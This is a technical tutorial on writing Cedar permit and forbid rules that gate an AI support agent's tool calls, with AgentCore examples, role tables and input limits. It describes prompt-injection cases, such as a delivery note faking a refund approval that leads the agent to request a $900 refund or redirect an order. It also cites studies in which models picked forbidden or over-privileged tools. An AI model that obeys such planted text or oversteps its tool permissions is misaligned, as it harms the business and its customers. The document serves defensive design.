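# Writing authorization rules for AI agents' tools: role allowlists, input conditions and forbid rules

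## How a tool call is checked against permit and forbid rules

An authorization rule for an AI agent permits or forbids one kind of action, such as issuing a refund or deleting a customer's record. A program outside the AI model holds the rules and checks each action against them before it happens. Companies have long used similar rules to control which employees may open which files, and most of the theory comes from that use. With an AI agent, the requester is instead a language model, whose next action nobody can predict for certain and which may have just read a message from an attacker.

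Here, an agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act. The model itself only produces text. The software supplies a list of tools, each an ordinary function with a name and named arguments. When the model's output contains a request to run one of them, the software runs it and returns the result to the model as text. This request, known as a tool call, contains the tool's name and a value for each argument. Many agents send their calls in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

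For example, a retailer's staff might use a support agent with six tools: `get_order`, `update_address`, `process_refund`, `apply_discount`, `export_customers` and `delete_customer`. The staff have three roles: viewers look things up, clerks may give refunds under $200, and supervisors may give refunds under $1,000. The rule writer has to list the tools each role may call, limit the arguments of those calls, decide which restrictions no permit can override, and keep testing rules separate from production rules. This work depends on how the policy engine, the component that stores the rules, decides a single call.

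### Why the check sits outside the model

Putting the $200 limit in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, is easy but not enough. The AWS article *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a model does not reliably distinguish commands from data, because both reach it as tokens. Suppose a customer writes in an order's delivery note that head office has approved a $900 refund. When the agent runs `get_order`, the note comes back with the rest of the record and becomes part of the model's input. Security engineers call this prompt injection. A model can also misread its instructions or invent an approval without any attacker being involved. A prompt may keep refunds under the limit nearly always, but that is not reliable enough when money is at stake.

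The limit could instead go into the code of `process_refund`. That is sturdier, as AWS acknowledges, but it scatters the checks across many tools, which makes them hard to audit. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in ordinary web software. In its example, the function that fetches a list in a to-do application first runs four nested tests to check whether the user is an administrator, the owner, a reader or an editor. Leaving out one "not" changes who gets in, and mistakes of that kind account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. An auditor has to read the program to learn who may do what, and adding a role means editing the code in several places. *Cedar* replaces the tests with a single request to a separate engine, which applies rules that people can read without reading the program.

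AWS also considers two alternatives to such an engine. A fixed workflow removes much of the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a model. Human approval is appropriate for critical operations, but people who must approve every call get tired and start approving by habit.

The model's text has no effect on the world until software runs a tool, so that is the point to guard. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call, checks it with the policy engine, and then forwards or refuses it. Text in a delivery note cannot change the engine's rules, because the engine does not follow instructions in the note.

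The rules apply only to calls that go through the gateway, so if the support agent also had a password to the customer database, it could bypass them and delete records directly. The engine also checks only whether a call follows the rules, not whether it is sensible, so it allows a clerk's $150 refund on the wrong order.

### One refund, from the model's output to the tool

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for building and running agents, and its Policy component enforces rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, developers create a policy engine, store rules in it, and associate it with a gateway. They can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source authorization language that AWS developed. Here, "rule" means a single permit or forbid statement, which Cedar's documents call a policy, and "rule set" means all the rules in one engine.

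A clerk has signed in, and the company's login server has issued a token, a small signed file of facts about her. Each fact is a claim. One claim, `sub`, identifies her as `clerk-17`, and another gives her role as `clerk`. A customer's lamp has arrived broken, and she asks the agent to refund $150. The model's output contains this call:

```json
{
  "name": "SupportTools___process_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 150 }
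}
```

The prefix is the name under which the retailer registered its tools at the gateway. Three underscores join it to the tool's own name, as in AWS's *Schema constraints*, although AWS's *Policy Overview* uses two in similar names. The number of underscores matters because AgentCore checks each rule against a schema, a machine-readable list it generates of the gateway's tools and their argument types. It is safer to copy a name from the schema than from an example.

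The agent's software sends the call to the gateway along with the clerk's token. The token must be verified before its claims can be relied on. AWS says that AgentCore Runtime, the companion service that hosts agents, does this by verifying the token's cryptographic signature, confirming that it has not expired, and checking that the trusted login server issued it. The gateway then assembles a request with four parts.

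| Part | Value for this refund | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal: who is asking | `AgentCore::OAuthUser::"clerk-17"`, with the tag `role` set to `clerk` | The token |
| Action: which tool | `AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund"` | The tool name in the model's output |
| Resource: what it is called on | The retailer's gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context: further facts | `input.order_id` is `A-1042`, `input.amount` is 150 | The arguments in the model's output |

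In AgentCore, the resource is always a gateway, and the context contains the order number along with the other arguments. In most other uses of Cedar, the resource is the thing being acted on, such as an order, a photo or a to-do list.

The engine now looks for a rule that covers the request. This one does:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
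  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "clerk" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The first word is the effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The three lines in parentheses form the scope. The principal must be of the type `OAuthUser`, meaning a caller who presented a token. The word `is` tests only the type, so any caller of that type matches. The action must be this one tool, and the resource must be this one gateway. It helps to name the gateway because the rules in an engine apply to every gateway associated with that engine.

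The `when` block holds the conditions. Its first line checks whether the token carried a role. If it didn't, the test is false and evaluation stops there, because `&&` evaluates its right-hand side only if the left-hand side is true. Without this check, a token with no role would cause an error on the second line, which compares the role. The third line compares the amount, which the example treats as a whole number of dollars. `<` is strict, so the permit doesn't cover a refund of exactly $200, as "under $200" requires. This boundary is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that allows refunds of "$500 or less" but writes it with `< 500`, which doesn't allow a refund of exactly $500.

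The clerk's call passes all three scope tests. It also meets the conditions: the role is present, it is `clerk`, and 150 is less than 200. No forbid rule covers the call. The engine returns Allow, the gateway passes the call to `process_refund`, and the customer gets $150. If the model had written 250, the last comparison would have failed, and with no other permit rule covering the call, the gateway would have refused it without running `process_refund`.

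### The decision rule

A rule covers a call when the call meets the rule's scope and all its conditions. Let *P* be the set of calls that at least one permit covers, and *F* the set of calls that at least one forbid covers. The engine allows the calls that are in *P* and not in *F*:

allowed = *P* \ *F*

With *m* permits and *n* forbids, each covering its own set of calls, that is

allowed = (*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₘ) \ (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₙ)

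The Cedar documentation sets out the same logic in steps. If any forbid rule evaluates to true, the answer is Deny. If none does but at least one permit rule evaluates to true, the answer is Allow. Otherwise, the answer is Deny.

Suppose the retailer's engine holds four rules. The first is the clerk's permit, and the second is a matching permit for supervisors with a limit of $1,000. The third permits supervisors to call `delete_customer`; somebody added it for a data clean-up and forgot to remove it. The fourth forbids every call to `delete_customer`.

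| Call | In *P*? | In *F*? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk refunds $150 | Yes | No | Allow |
| Clerk refunds $250 | No | No | Deny |
| Supervisor refunds $250 | Yes | No | Allow |
| Supervisor deletes a customer | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Viewer deletes a customer | No | Yes | Deny |

The second row shows default deny. No rule forbids clerks from refunding $250, but no permit covers the call either, so it is outside *P* and therefore outside *P* \ *F*. An engine with no rules has an empty *P* and refuses every call, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out. A forbid never allows a call, even if it has an exception. If the retailer rewrote its forbid to cover `delete_customer` "unless the caller is a supervisor", the exception would remove supervisors' calls from *F* but not add them to *P*, so supervisors would still need a permit.

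The order of the rules has no effect in Cedar, because a union of sets is the same in any order. Two teams can therefore add rules to the same engine without agreeing on where to put them. Many firewalls instead check their rules from the top and stop at the first match. On such a system, the supervisor could delete the customer if the forgotten permit came before the forbid, but not if it came after. In Cedar, a new permit can only enlarge *P* and a new forbid can only enlarge *F*, which matters when choosing which restrictions to write as forbids.

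The engine returns its decision along with the rules that determined it. For an Allow, these are the permit rules that matched the call. For a Deny, they are the forbid rules that matched it. If a Deny comes with no rules, the call was denied because no permit matched. Anyone reading the logs can therefore tell a missing permit from a deliberate ban.

Evaluating a rule can end in an error, for instance when a condition reads a field that does not exist. Cedar skips such a rule, so it adds nothing to *P* or to *F*. Its designers considered refusing the call whenever any rule raised an error. They decided against it because an application that ran well on 100 rules might start refusing every request because of a mistake in the 101st, as the Cedar documentation explains. But while skipping a faulty permit can block a legitimate refund, skipping a faulty forbid may allow the call it was meant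 to stop. An application can guard against this by reading the errors that the engine reports and refusing the call itself. Checking the rules against the schema beforehand prevents most of these errors, and AgentCore requires that check.

One can be unusually sure that Cedar's engine follows the formula. Cutler and colleagues wrote a formal model of the language in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved among other things that a request is denied if any forbid evaluates to true and that no request is allowed without a permit. AWS also lists order independence among the properties it has proved. The proofs concern the model, but the engine people run is a separate program in Rust, so the team fed both the same random inputs and compared the results. Working on the proofs also exposed several bugs in the design. None of this helps with a rule that correctly expresses the wrong intention.

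### Claims and arguments

The principal in the clerk's request came from a signed token, while the model supplied the action and the arguments. Rules can test information from both sources, as the clerk's permit does, but the information from the token deserves more trust.

AWS illustrates the difference with a permit for bulk discounts, which requires a customer tier of Platinum and an order of at least 50 items. The model cannot invent the tier, which is a claim, but it supplies the quantity itself in the call. If the false approval that the customer planted in a delivery note misleads the model, it might request a $900 refund and add a `role` argument with the value `supervisor`. The extra argument would not help, because the supervisors' permit reads the role from the tags on the principal, which the gateway filled in from the clerk's token. To change those tags, the attacker would have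 to forge the login server's signature.

The model can, however, write any number for the amount. The limit still holds because `process_refund` pays out the same number that the engine tested. If the model writes 900, the engine refuses the call, and if it writes 150 to get past the engine, the customer receives $150.

A tool acts on the refund amount in a call, but an order date only reports a fact, and the model may report it wrongly. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which the rule takes from the arguments of the call. If the model writes last week's date for a two-year-old order, the engine applies the rule correctly to a false date, and the refund goes through unless the tool checks the date against its own records. The retailer would do better to have `process_refund` look up the order and check its age there. The order number in the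 clerk's call has a similar weakness, since her permit does not test whose order it is. A limit on each call also does not stop ten refunds of $150 in a row, which would require a condition on earlier calls.

Claims distinguish the three roles only if the agent's software sends the gateway the token of the person it is working for. If the support agent signed in once under a shared account and used that token for all staff, every call would carry the same role, whether it was made for a clerk or a supervisor. Claims also depend on the login method. According to AWS, a gateway that identifies callers through the company's AWS accounts instead of tokens has no tags, so its rules have to match patterns in the caller's identifier.

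### Origins and present use

In 1975, long before language models, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information in computer systems, and three of them fit this design closely. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access its job requires, which is why the clerk's permit names one tool and a ceiling. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless something grants it, which is default deny. Complete mediation means checking every access, and a gateway can do this only if the agent has no other route to its tools. AWS applied the same decision rule to people and programs in its cloud accounts before it had agents to control. AWS notes that, like Cedar, its access management system, IAM, denies access by default, gives forbids priority over permits, and reaches the same decision regardless of the order of the rules.

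Cedar began as a language for ordinary applications. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, tested it on three sample applications, none of which was an agent. They found it 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, two other open-source authorization languages. Speed probably matters less for agents, since an agent spends far longer waiting for its model than for its policy engine. Cedar's greater advantage for agents is that software can analyse its rules mathematically.

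AWS gave Cedar to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after shared open-source projects, in late 2025. AgentCore Policy was then in preview, and it became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In the summer AWS released a second language, Dogwood, which InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes. Plain Cedar considers only the current request, while Dogwood adds conditions on what the agent did earlier. In AgentCore, rules can also test scores from safety filters, such as the likelihood that a text contains a prompt attack. AWS now tells its customers to write their rules in Dogwood. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and AWS's *Temporal policies* confirms that the decision rule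 is the same, so the clerk's permit would work unchanged.

Companies other than Amazon have also begun to adopt Cedar. NVIDIA's OpenShell is software that confines agents to a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the system. In November, Raman (2026) announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that the project is adopting Cedar for its sandbox rules. He says it chose Cedar because it is an open industry standard, because a program can always determine how two Cedar rule sets differ, and because it could eventually support rules about earlier actions.

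## Listing the tools each role may call

The clerk's refund permit lets one role call one tool. A full rule set has to cover every role and every tool, but many agents run without any such rules. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks software security risks, now places "excessive agency" third in its list for language-model applications. An allowlist names the tools a role may call, and default deny refuses the rest.

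### From an inventory to a table

The first step is to list the tools. On AgentCore, the generated schema is the best source, because the list an agent receives can omit tools its current user isn't allowed to call. The inventory should also note what the rules don't cover. An MCP server can publish documents, called resources, alongside its tools, and according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway always lets callers list and read them, whatever the engine's rules. If the retailer published its customer file as a resource, blocking calls to `export_customers` would not protect the file.

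Each tool then needs a mark showing whether it reads, writes or destroys data. It also helps to mark where the data goes. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) had two people with a security background sort the tools of two public benchmarks into read, write, outbound and execute, and treated everything except read as high-risk. The retailer needs the "outbound" mark for `export_customers`, which changes no record but can send the whole customer list out of the company. A reviewer who checked only for changes would pass it as harmless.

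Roles should be named after jobs, so that whoever fills in the table can ask whether the job needs the tool. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, who sell a system of this kind, use names such as Tier 1 Support and Billing Admin in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). At the retailer, viewers answer questions about orders, clerks fix ordinary problems, and supervisors handle the expensive ones.

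Whoever writes the rules decides whether each role may call each tool. Only a yes needs a justification, which is a task somebody can name that the role needs the tool for.

| Tool | Effect | Viewer | Clerk | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Reads one order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `update_address` | Writes | No | Yes | Yes |
| `process_refund` | Writes, pays out money | No | Under $200 | Under $1,000 |
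| `apply_discount` | Writes | No | No | Yes |
| `export_customers` | Reads in bulk, sends data out | No | No | No |
| `delete_customer` | Destroys | No | No | No |

Eight of the 18 cells allow a call: one for viewers, three for clerks and four for supervisors. Nobody can export or delete customers through the agent. Staff who must delete a record, for example after a privacy request, can use the ordinary administration software.

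It helps to read down each column for tools that could be misused together. Stevens (2026), in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, points out that each tool usually has an owner and an access review, but the chain between tools often has neither. In the clerk's column, `get_order` returns text written by customers, and `update_address` changes where a parcel goes. A malicious instruction in a delivery note could lead the agent to redirect an order, and the table allows both calls.

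Luo and colleagues measured such chains by linking two tools if the output of one could be an input to the other, then calculating what share of all high-risk tools an attacker could reach from one compromised tool. When they chose each role's tools with these links in mind, the share fell from 27.3% to 15.9%. The number of roles stayed the same and the agents completed about as many tasks, so the length of a role's tool list is a poor guide to how much damage it permits.

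### From the table to permits

Five permits cover the eight cells. All three roles may call `get_order` on the same terms, so they can share one permit. Clerks and supervisors can share another for addresses:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___update_address",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
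)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  ["clerk", "supervisor"].contains(principal.getTag("role"))
};
```

Refunds take two permits because the ceilings differ, and discounts take one.

Grouping rules by tool makes it easy to see who may give refunds. Cedar also accepts a list of actions in the scope, so the retailer could instead group rules by role to see what a clerk may do. Either way, one rule should cover several role and tool pairs only if they share the same conditions. A permit that covered both `get_order` and `process_refund` could not simply test the amount, because `get_order` has no amount argument and the rule would fail the check against the schema.

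Some login servers put permission labels called scopes into the token instead of a role. Sahajwani builds an HR agent this way in *3 Steps to RBAC for AI Agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Each tool has one permit rule, which uses a text pattern to check for the required scope. Such patterns can match too much. For example, the one for pay data accepts any text containing `hr-dlp-gateway/comp`, so it would also accept a scope added later called `hr-dlp-gateway/complaints`.

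### Adding a seventh tool

If the retailer registers a seventh tool, `issue_gift_card`, the table grows to 21 cells. No existing permit names the new tool, so none of the three roles may call it until someone adds a permit for it.

A rule writer in a hurry might instead have given supervisors a permit that leaves the action open:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action,
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
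)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "supervisor"
};
```

The bare word `action` matches every tool on the gateway, as does `action in AgentCore::Action::"CallTool"`, since AWS puts every tool's action in that group. With either in their permit, supervisors could export and delete customers. They could also exceed their $1,000 limit, because the engine takes the union of all permits and this one doesn't limit the amount.

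The retailer could patch the hole by forbidding exports, deletions and refunds of $1,000 or more. With six tools, the patched rules would then match the supervisor's column exactly. Let *T* be the set of all tools on the gateway. Named permits allow the same four tools whatever *T* becomes, whereas the patched rules allow

*T* \ {`export_customers`, `delete_customer`}

which grows whenever *T* does. Once `issue_gift_card` joins the gateway, supervisors' agents can call it for any amount the tool accepts.

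People also notice a missing permit sooner than one that is too broad. A supervisor will complain if the agent cannot issue gift cards, but nobody complains about a permit that is too broad, because everything still works.

### Whose role counts

In the example so far, the role belongs to the employee. But the agent also has its own identity, so someone has to decide whether the rules should test the employee's role or the agent's identity.

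If a rule checks only the agent's identity, every user can do whatever the agent is allowed to do. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists this as a common mistake, in which the system drops the user's identity and runs every call with the agent's permissions. A viewer could then get a refund from an agent that clerks also use. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own privileges for somebody who lacks them.

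Testing only the user's role has a different weakness. Suppose the retailer runs a second agent meant only to look up orders. If a supervisor uses it, a planted instruction could make the agent issue refunds because her role allows them.

To require both, a rule writer might add one permit that lets supervisors call `process_refund` and another that lets the support agent call it. This does not work. Let *U* be the refund calls that come from supervisors and *G* the refund calls that come through the support agent. Two permits allow *U* ∪ *G*, while the retailer wanted *U* ∩ *G*. The results differ in two of the four cases:

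| Who asks for a refund under $1,000 | Two separate permits | One permit with both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor through the support agent | Allow | Allow |
| Supervisor through the look-up agent | Allow | Deny |
| Viewer through the support agent | Allow | Deny |
| Viewer through the look-up agent | Deny | Deny |

The intersection takes a single permit. If the login server writes the agent's name into the token as a claim called `client_id`, the conditions read:

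```
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "supervisor" &&
  principal.hasTag("client_id") &&
  principal.getTag("client_id") == "support-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 1000
};
```

The clerk's refund permit needs the same extra test, as does every other permit that should depend on the agent. A single forbid rule can impose the agent's limit on all of them. According to AWS, AgentCore's hosting service issues a token that binds the user's identity to the agent's, but a rule like this one can test only the claims about the caller that reach the gateway.

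Whether a tool should run with the employee's authority or the agent's can vary from tool to tool. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, works through an office agent with four tool servers. Document searches run as the employee, so they return only what that person could already read. The agent can propose an email but not send one. After an employee approves it, the company's server sends it with that employee's authority, and the agent never holds a mail token. Ticketing also runs as the employee, because only she can grant access to her account with the vendor. Database queries run as the agent, because its tasks read a fixed set of tables and matching rows to employees would require extra machinery. Stevens notes that anyone who controls the company's server could still act as recently active employees.

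When the support agent runs without a user, such as to check for late orders overnight, it has only its own authority, so the retailer should give it a separate role with its own column in the table. That column probably needs only one yes, for `get_order`.

### Hiding tools from the model

An agent usually starts by asking the gateway which tools are available. AgentCore leaves out any that the current user could never call. It identifies these tools by partial evaluation, which means evaluating the rules while some facts are still missing. Open Policy Agent's *Partial Evaluation* explains the same technique in OPA, the engine that runs Rego. The caller marks certain inputs as unknown, the engine evaluates everything that does not depend on them, and what remains becomes a new, simpler policy.

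When the clerk's agent asks for the list, the gateway knows her role but has no arguments to test, because the model has not yet proposed a call. The engine can settle some permits immediately and reduce others to a leftover condition:

| Tool | What remains of the permits for a clerk | In her list? |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | True | Yes |
| `update_address` | True | Yes |
| `process_refund` | `context.input.amount < 200` | Yes |
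| `apply_discount` | False | No |
| `export_customers` | No permit exists | No |
| `delete_customer` | No permit exists | No |

The supervisors' refund permit also drops out, because its role test is false for a clerk. AWS's rule is that a caller may see a tool if any set of circumstances exists in which the engine would permit a call to it. With *P* and *F* as before, the gateway lists tool *t* for caller *p* if

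there is some input *x* for which (*p*, *t*, *x*) is in *P* \ *F*

When the agent makes a call, the engine checks whether the value of *x* in that call passes. *Beyond Denial* (2026) describes an extension that gives the agent the leftover condition so that it can plan within the limit. The clerk's agent could then tell her immediately that a $250 refund needs a supervisor.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared hiding forbidden tools from a model with telling it which tools it may use. Each of the 200 test tasks tempted the model to use a forbidden tool. With the allowlist in the prompt, three small models still chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of the tasks. With the forbidden tools hidden, the rate was zero, which was almost inevitable because the test made each model choose from the tools it saw.

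In Uppala's follow-up, the models received 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, and this time they were free to call nothing. When the forbidden tools were hidden, Qwen 2.5 7B made no call in 86% of cases, up from 35%. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 13% to 29%, so it still usually called a tool that could not do the job. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, whether or not the forbidden tools were hidden. A weak model that cannot see `apply_discount` might therefore try `process_refund` instead, and a clerk's permits would allow that for small amounts.

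Hiding tools from an agent cannot replace checking each call. `process_refund` is in the clerk's list, yet the engine must still refuse a $250 refund. A model can also produce the name of a tool that was never in its list, by guessing it or finding it in a planted note. A person's role may also change after the agent fetches the list. Uppala's gateway checks every call a second time to catch invented and planted names. AgentCore runs listing and calling as separate operations, and AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* requires the gateway to hold a separate permission for each.

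Sahajwani writes in a tutorial that Cedar blocks forbidden calls but leaves the tool list complete, and adds a program to filter the list. This conflicts with AWS's documentation. A team can check its own gateway by requesting the list with a viewer's token. At the retailer, the request should return only `get_order` if the gateway filters the list.

### Too many roles and unused permits

Each new role adds a column of decisions, and roles multiply quickly when they encode more than the job. If the retailer split its three roles across four countries and two brands, it would have 24 roles and 144 cells. Changing the clerks' refund ceiling would mean editing eight permits. Most columns would also be identical, which is the clearest sign of this problem. The retailer can avoid it by keeping three roles, carrying the country and brand as separate claims, and testing those claims only in the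 permits where they matter.

Having too few roles also causes problems. Luo and colleagues found that when they forced unlike tasks into one role, either tasks failed or the role ended up with more tools than each task needed. Adding roles helped a great deal at first and then hardly at all, so they stopped adding them when the gains levelled off. Their method produced 6.7 roles on average, compared with 15.6 and 18.3 for two older methods that derive roles from records of past use.

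| Method | Roles | Tools per role | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool allowed | 1 | 45.7 | 79.4% |
| Older method, basic | 18.3 | 21.4 | 64.2% |
| Older method, tolerant of noisy records | 15.6 | 19.0 | 67.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | 6.7 | 9.9 | 78.2% |

The older methods had more roles, more tools in each role and more failed tasks. The tasks were simulated and used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o, and the roles grouped tasks rather than employees, so seven roles is not a target for a retailer. The result still shows that adding roles doesn't necessarily narrow access.

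Copying roles from the organisation chart can easily create too many, because the chart records who reports to whom, and two titles may need exactly the same tools. It can also give senior staff tools they don't need. The head of customer service outranks every supervisor but may never issue a refund herself. If she gets refund authority because of her position, an attacker who misleads her agent gets it too. Signs of these problems include matching columns under different titles and senior roles whose permits never appear in the logs.

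Unused permits are easy to find because the engine records which permit allowed each call. AWS recommends a quarterly review to remove them. But call counts can be misleading about which tools a role needs. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used a command-line shell in 31% of runs, which made the shell look necessary. When the researchers removed the shell, the assistant read a copy of the logs with a file-reading tool and succeeded about as often. When they removed the file-reading tool, success fell from 93% to 5%.

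The older methods also discarded tools that agents rarely called but needed. If supervisors have not used `apply_discount` since the spring sale, the retailer should check whether they will need it for the next sale before deleting the permit. For a heavily used permit, it is better to remove it in a test environment and see whether agents can still do the work.

### Tools too general to list

An allowlist does little to limit a role if it includes a tool that can do almost anything. A shell can run any program on its machine, including one that uses a stored password to delete customers, so a no beside `delete_customer` in the table gives little protection if the role may also call a shell. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools where possible and offer more granular ones.

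A raw SQL tool, which runs whatever database query the model writes, is a harder case because people have good reasons to want one. In *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, Platonov and Turner (2026) describe the one their software consultancy, Evil Martians, gave to Ocean, an in-house assistant that answered staff questions about projects, people and revenue. The tool accepted any single `SELECT`, the SQL command that reads data, and rejected commands that change data. This seemed safe while most of the data was open to the whole company.

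Then the company moved its peer reviews into the same application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. Nobody was sure, so the team tested it with demonstration data, asking for all active review assignments with their feedback and scores. Ocean returned them along with the reviewers' names, which the team had not requested. No attacker was involved, the prompt contained no trick, and the tool could only read data. A role-by-tool table would have marked this tool "reads", which looks harmless, and allowed every employee to call it.

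The team considered splitting the tool into a narrow one for each kind of question. But staff kept asking questions nobody had foreseen, such as which projects two people had worked on at the same time, and each question would have needed a new tool or argument. A prototype that generated look-up tools from the application's access rules worked, but every rule made the tool list longer and the prototype was harder to audit than the rules themselves, so the team deleted most of it.

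The team ended up with two tools. `database_query` still takes SQL, but a parser first finds every table in the query, and the tool rejects the query if any of them has restricted rows or columns. For restricted tables, `authorized_model_query` accepts only simple filters, a choice of columns, an ordering and a limit, and it applies the application's existing access rules for the employee who asked. Neither tool can reach a table that nobody has classified. When the team repeated the test, the feedback and scores never reached the model. Mixed questions took more calls, however. Ocean also refused harmless requests that contained words like "all" until the team explained in its prompt that "all" meant everything the user was allowed to see.

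Splitting is better for the retailer. Its staff ask a few predictable questions, and `get_order` answers most of them. Each narrow tool has its own row in the table and arguments that a rule can test. The engine receives a SQL query as one long string. Cedar can compare that string with a text pattern, but it cannot determine which tables and rows the query would read.

When questions are as unpredictable as Ocean's, it makes more sense to keep the general tool and restrict it at the data layer. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* (2026) describes an AWS setup in which the policy engine decides whether the user may call the query tool, and the data service then limits the rows and columns that user can see. The drawback is that an auditor must read two sets of rules. A shell is harder to restrict this way, and one that can't be removed should run in a sandbox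 that contains no passwords.

Limiting an agent to the read-only version of a tool protects the data from changes, but it does not control who may read what, as Ocean showed. For example, Google's BigQuery database service offers `execute_sql` and `execute_sql_readonly`, and Stevens allows the office agent to call only `execute_sql_readonly`.

A split also achieves little if the general tool stays available. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but temporary faults such as connection errors could lead even a model with a low rate to use the powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one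 narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If the retailer kept a raw SQL tool as a fallback for `get_order`, a brief outage might make the agent use it.

Even narrow tools leave some choices to the model. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of an allowlisted `send_money` tool, which the model can still use to pay any recipient. Similarly, a clerk's agent that may call `process_refund` can refund any amount the tool accepts, unless the permit rule also checks the amount.

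## Setting limits on the arguments of a call

The clerk's permit already limits refunds with `context.input.amount < 200`. A test like this on a call's arguments or context is called an input condition, and the rule applies only if the test holds. The retailer can use input conditions to set different limits for clerks and supervisors on the same tool, and can change a limit by editing one number.

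### Why the limit belongs in the permit

If the retailer put the limit in the system prompt, a $900 refund would be less likely but still possible. The same would be true if it put the limit in the tool's description, the text the model reads to learn what the tool does.

*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) compares describing a limit to the agent with enforcing it in software. The example is a bank's `transfer_funds` tool, which needs a compliance code for any transfer over $10,000. One version states this requirement only in the descriptions of its arguments. The other includes it in the tool's declared input format, where software can check it. Caldeira sent each version a $12,500 transfer without the code. The first version passed the call to the bank's ledger, which refused it with the message "transfer rejected", and the agent gave up. The second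 version refused the call before it reached the ledger and named the missing field. The agent then copied the code from the user's prompt, and the transfer went through. Caldeira left the code out on purpose, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often a model omits it.

A machine-checked input format suits limits that apply to everyone, such as a ban on negative refunds. It checks only the arguments, so it can't set different limits for clerks and supervisors or confirm that somebody approved a payment. Caldeira's agent could read the compliance code in both the prompt and the published format, and he notes that a real bank would verify the approval on its own server.

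The retailer could also create a tool for each amount band, such as `process_refund_under_200` and `process_refund_under_1000`, but each tool's code would still have to check the amount. To raise the clerks' limit to $250, the retailer would have to change that code, rename the tool and update every rule that uses the old name. Each extra tool also enlarges the schema, which, according to AWS's *Limitations*, can't exceed 400 KB for all the gateways that share an engine. Separate tools for each band make sense mainly when the gateway can allow or refuse a tool by name but can't read its arguments.

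Some checks belong in the tool's own code. In Caldeira's demonstration, the ledger rejects an illegal transfer whichever version of the tool the agent uses. `process_refund` should reject any refund that exceeds what the customer spent. This limit depends on the retailer's order records, which the engine can't read. It should also apply to refunds that staff make in the ordinary administration software, which bypasses the gateway. The tool can also check the order and record the refund in one database transaction, so that two simultaneous calls can't both succeed.

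The retailer can therefore use permits to set limits that depend on who is asking, so that an auditor can find them. It can use the tool itself to set limits that depend on the order.

### The two refund permits

The clerks' permit and the supervisors' permit differ only in the role and the ceiling:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
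  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "clerk" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};

permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
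)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "supervisor" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount < 1000
};
```

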